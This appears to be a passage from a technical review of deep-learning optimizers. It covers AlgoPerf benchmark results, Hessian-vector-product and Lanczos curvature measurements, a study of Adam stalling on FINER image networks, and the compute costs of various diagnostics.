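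With the altered tasks included, entries missed the target in 21% of cases under external tuning and 37% under self-tuning. AdamG, a self-tuning method, missed every target. On ResNet-50, the hardest task, Distributed Shampoo and the baseline each reached the target with at least one seed, but not reliably. Only Generalized Adam, which could choose between Adam-like updates and SGD, reached it reliably, but it failed on Conformer, a speech recognition network.

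Leaving out the altered tasks would have made only two entries trade places in the ranking, and Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues recommend replacing them with one or two new tasks. Entries that worked on the original tasks were thus fairly robust to small changes, although knowing that there would be a hidden test may have discouraged overfitting. Scoring only three of the tasks would have saved computing time and still identified weak entries, but would have changed the ranking substantially.

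AlgoPerf has also shown that some optimizers need more tuning than their names suggest. Learning-rate-free methods estimate a suitable step length during training, for example from how far the parameters have already moved. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, found that these methods did poorly with their published defaults. Even with settings chosen to work well across all the tasks, the best of them scored slightly below NAdamW tuned the same way.

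### The 2026 results

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest self-tuning results. The benchmark now has nine tasks, including a language model, and uses newer GPUs. Each of the 13 entries had to use the same configuration for all nine tasks, except for the batch size. None reached the ResNet-50 target. The table shows nine of the entries, with the software framework each used.

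| Entry | Score | Targets reached | Missed, besides ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2, PyTorch | 0.57 | 6 | language model, vision transformer |
| AdamW, entered as AdEMAMix, PyTorch | 0.52 | 6 | vision transformer, one speech model |
| NAdamW baseline, JAX | 0.45 | 5 | vision transformer, both speech models |
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2, JAX | 0.44 | 5 | translation, both speech models |
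| Muon, PyTorch | 0.42 | 4 | MRI images, vision transformer, both speech models |
| Muon, JAX | 0.28 | 3 | ad clicks, molecules, translation, both speech models |
| Lion, PyTorch | 0.28 | 4 | ad clicks, vision transformer, both speech models |
| AdEMAMix, PyTorch | 0.25 | 3 | ad clicks, vision transformer, translation, both speech models |
| DiLoCo, JAX | 0.13 | 2 | all except MRI images and language model |

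Schedule-Free AdamW averages the parameters instead of decaying the learning rate. DiLoCo takes a series of AdamW steps and then applies momentum to their combined movement.

Many of these failures have little to do with the loss surface. The winning method missed the language-model target in PyTorch but reached it in JAX, using a third of the allowed time. Across all 13 entries, every success on the vision transformer came from JAX and every success on speech came from PyTorch. PyTorch entries took 1.7 to 1.9 times as long per step as the JAX baseline on the vision transformer, but less than a third as long on Conformer. The entries used different batch sizes, so software alone may not explain these ratios, but some runs clearly failed because they were too slow to reach the target within the time limit.

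Other failures came from errors in the code. The original Schedule-Free AdamW evaluated ResNet-50 at the averaged parameters but with normalization statistics collected at different parameters. Correcting this made training stable, though the network still missed the target. In the second-place entry, AdEMAMix's slow momentum average was supposed to phase in over 500,000 steps. No task lasted nearly that long, so the entry was effectively a well-tuned AdamW.

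Some entries also missed their targets only narrowly. When Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues made every target 10% easier, six entries reached the ResNet-50 target, and the true AdEMAMix entry rose from twelfth place to second. A missed target is therefore not evidence that an optimizer diverged or stalled far above the attainable loss.

A separate experiment tested how much performance depends on tuning. For each of four optimizers, the researchers tried the same 100 settings on all nine tasks. Each run's score was the time limit divided by the actual or projected time to reach the target, or zero if the run would need more than twice the limit. A setting failed if its average score was 0.2 or less.

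| Optimizer | Settings that failed | Best single setting | Best setting for each task | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 70% | 0.99 | 1.51 | 65.5% |
| DiLoCo | 1% | 0.79 | 1.28 | 61.4% |
| Muon | 71% | 0.93 | 1.97 | 47.0% |
| AdEMAMix | 85% | 0.58 | 1.40 | 41.5% |

Muon was the fastest when tuned for each task but lost more than half of its score when all tasks shared one setting. DiLoCo's low failure rate makes it look far more robust than the others, partly because its learning rates ranged only from 0.0003 to 0.001, while Muon's ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01. The share of its score that an optimizer keeps under a shared setting is a fairer comparison, though it also depends on the search range.

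### Measuring curvature without the full Hessian

A benchmark shows that an optimizer failed, but usually not why. Measuring the Hessian on the actual task can help identify the cause. A Hessian-vector product gives Hv for any chosen direction v without storing the full matrix. The software computes the gradient g, multiplies it by v to get a single number, and differentiates that number:

Hv = ∇(g · v).

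In the valley with curvatures 100 and 1, the gradient g is (100x, y). For v = (1, 1), g · v is 100x + y, and its gradient is (100, 1), which is Hv. Computing Hv this way takes about as much computation as two gradients.

Repeatedly multiplying a vector by H turns it toward the direction of highest curvature. One product turns (1, 1) into (100, 1), and the curvature along the vector rises from 50.5 to 99.99. The Lanczos method gets more information from the same products by keeping every vector, making each one perpendicular to the others, and building a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the largest and smallest eigenvalues of H. With two parameters, two products normally give both curvatures exactly. For Adam, rescaling the vector by D^(−1/2) before and after each product gives the preconditioned curvatures.

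The method also gives each estimated curvature a weight, the share of the starting vector's squared length that lies in directions with roughly that curvature. With random starting vectors, the total weight on negative curvatures estimates the share of all directions that curve downward. Starting from the gradient instead shows how much of the gradient lies in steep, flat or downward-curving directions.

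The diagonal of H can also be estimated by drawing random vectors z with entries of 1 and −1, multiplying z by Hz entry by entry, and averaging the results. For H = (5, 3; 3, 5), the product is (8, 8) when z = (1, 1) and (2, 2) when z = (1, −1), and their average is the diagonal, (5, 5). The diagonal mass ρ is the sum of the squared diagonal entries divided by the sum of all squared entries, which is 50/68, or about 0.74, for this H. It is 1 when the valley runs along a parameter axis, as in H₁, and about ½ for the rotated valley H₂.

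### Where Adam stalls

Podorozhny applied these measurements in August 2026 to two artificial functions and to networks that represent an image or a three-dimensional shape. SIREN, WIRE and FINER are such networks. They take coordinates as input and differ mainly in their activation functions. In the table, κ is the condition number and the negative share is the proportion of curvatures below −0.001 times the largest. The last column compares tuned Adam with second-order methods.

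| Problem | κ | κ after Adam's scaling | Diagonal mass | Negative share | Result for Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small SIREN, 35,000 parameters | 490 | 31 | 0.04 | 0.92 | reaches the limit of numerical precision |
| SIREN, image | 1,600 | 99 | 0.09 | 0.09 | comparable |
| WIRE, image | 120,000 | 840 | 0.65 | 0.00 | comparable |
| FINER, image | 54,000 | 61 | 0.98 | 0.19 | much worse |
| SIREN, shape | 8,900 | 24 | 0.06 | 0.67 | comparable |
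| FINER, shape | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.58 | 0.68 | error 5.5 times as large |
| Multi-saddle function | 2,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 0.02 | 0.46 | stalls |
| Chebyshev-Rosenbrock function | undefined | 550,000 | 0.04 | 0.49 | stalls |

The preconditioned condition number separates the two artificial functions from the networks. Adam's scaling barely reduces it on the multi-saddle function, so Adam faces almost the same narrow valley as gradient descent. But it doesn't predict which networks Adam did worse on. FINER has a lower value than WIRE on images, yet Adam kept up with second-order methods only on WIRE.

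No other column identifies them either. The diagonal mass is low for all three SIREN networks, on which Adam did well, and highest for the FINER image network, on which it did badly. Adam reached the limit of precision on the small SIREN, where 92% of the curvatures were negative. Podorozhny regards many negative curvatures, together with a lasting share of the gradient in flat directions, as the main sign of a stall. But for the FINER image network, the share in flat directions was zero at the end of the run.

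The condition numbers may also be unreliable. Podorozhny defines κ as the largest curvature divided by the absolute value of the lowest, so κ can't exceed 1,000 if any curvature is below −0.001 times the largest. Four of the problems have a substantial negative share and a κ well above 1,000, so under these definitions the two columns can't describe the same Hessian at the same point.

### The FINER case

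In the most detailed example, FINER learned a single image of 240 × 240 pixels. Podorozhny developed ARC-φ₁, an optimizer that applies cubic regularization to blocks of parameters, and compared it with Adam. The results are in decibels, and each increase of 10 decibels means a tenfold lower mean squared error.

| Optimizer | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, 100,000 steps | 7 minutes | 67.7 dB |
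| Adam, 1 million steps | 70 minutes | 78.2 dB |
| ARC-φ₁, shorter run | 2 hours | 125.5 dB |
| ARC-φ₁, longer run | 4.8 hours | 133.5 dB |

The 55-decibel difference between the longest runs means an error about 340,000 times smaller. The eye can't see this difference, because errors stop being noticeable at around 50 decibels, but it could matter for scientific data.

Podorozhny concludes that Adam had stopped at a saddle point. At the start, 81% of the curvatures were negative, and without gradient noise, nothing pushes Adam off a point where the gradient is exactly zero. L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method, got stuck at 7.3 decibels, close to an image of uniform brightness. SOAP reached 77.7 decibels with Adam's best learning rate.

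The evidence for a saddle is incomplete. Adam was still making progress after 100,000 steps, and its squared error fell another elevenfold by 1 million. Oscillation at a fixed learning rate can also keep the loss high, as it did in matrix sensing. Lowering the rate late in the run would help distinguish the two explanations, because it would reduce oscillation but not remove a saddle.

The study has other limits. It has one author, compares Adam with that author's own optimizer, and does not give the two equal running times. All the network experiments fit images or shapes using all the data at each step. Language models are trained on minibatches, which add noise that can help an optimizer escape a saddle, so these results are weak evidence of how often Adam stalls in language models.

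### Curvature in larger networks

Curvature measurements have a better record as a warning of instability early in training. In *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) tracked the Hessian during training on many classification tasks. In successful runs, the parameters either avoided regions of high curvature or soon moved to flatter ones where training is stable at a higher learning rate. Warming up the learning rate improved stability as much as adding normalization layers or using special initializations.

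Measuring sharpness directly takes too much computation for routine use in large language models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) proposes critical sharpness, a substitute that takes less computation, and uses it on OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Critical sharpness followed the known patterns of sharpness at that scale, which makes it useful for monitoring but doesn't establish that it can predict a failure.

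Hessian-vector products can also detect sensitivity to small parameter changes that doesn't show in the loss. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calculates how a tiny difference in the parameters would spread through the gradient, Adam's two moving averages and the next step. The resulting score varied sevenfold during a smooth training run of a 77-million-parameter model.

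To test the score, they changed the weights by about one part in 100,000 at two checkpoints and continued training on the same batches. After 200 steps from the checkpoint with the highest score, the model's top prediction differed from the original's in 35.7% of cases, although the loss was nearly unchanged. After 1,000 steps, the predictions differed in about 27% of cases, compared with at most 1.5% from the checkpoint with the lowest score. Two further seeds showed the same contrast, at different points in training.

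This kind of sensitivity makes a run hard to reproduce but does not necessarily make it worse. Changing the order of the batches separated the runs even more. A stabilizing method that used the score to decide when to act reduced the disagreement to 0.83% but raised the validation loss by 0.11, a large increase if the aim is simply a good model.

### Costs and blind spots

A learning-rate sweep on a small model takes far less compute than a large training run. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a sweep of seven runs with a 100-million-parameter model on 2 billion tokens each takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Training the largest *K2-Horizon* model, which has 23 billion active parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens took about 250,000 times as many.

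Comparing optimizers properly takes much more compute. Semenov and colleagues used about 30,000 GPU hours to train 2,900 models. In the first AlgoPerf competition, scoring one entry took an average of 3,469 hours on an eight-GPU machine under external tuning and 1,847 hours under self-tuning.

A Lanczos estimate with 96 matrix-vector products, the number Podorozhny used, takes about as much computation as 192 gradients. Repeating it every 1,000 steps would add about 19% to the gradient computation if it used batches of the same size as training. Memory is a bigger obstacle, because the method stores all 96 vectors, which take up 384 gigabytes for a model with a billion parameters in 32-bit precision.

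| Method | Failures it can reveal | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate sweeps at several small sizes | slow divergence that worsens with size or learning rate | loss spikes, problems that appear only in large models |
| Pretraining comparisons | advantages that disappear with more data, larger batches or better tuning | failures beyond the tested size and length |
| AlgoPerf | settings that do not transfer between tasks, slow or faulty code | the cause of a failure, problems specific to very large models |
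| Curvature measurements on the task | steps near the stability threshold, valleys that Adam cannot rescale, negative curvature | outliers in the data, rounding errors, curvature that changes after the measurement |

Recording gradient norms takes almost no extra computation, but they were only a weak warning sign of spikes in the 375-billion-parameter run. Late failures from rounding error are easier to test for in advance, because they also occurred in models with 28 million parameters. Training one small model for the large model's full planned number of steps, in the same number format, would check for them with little compute.
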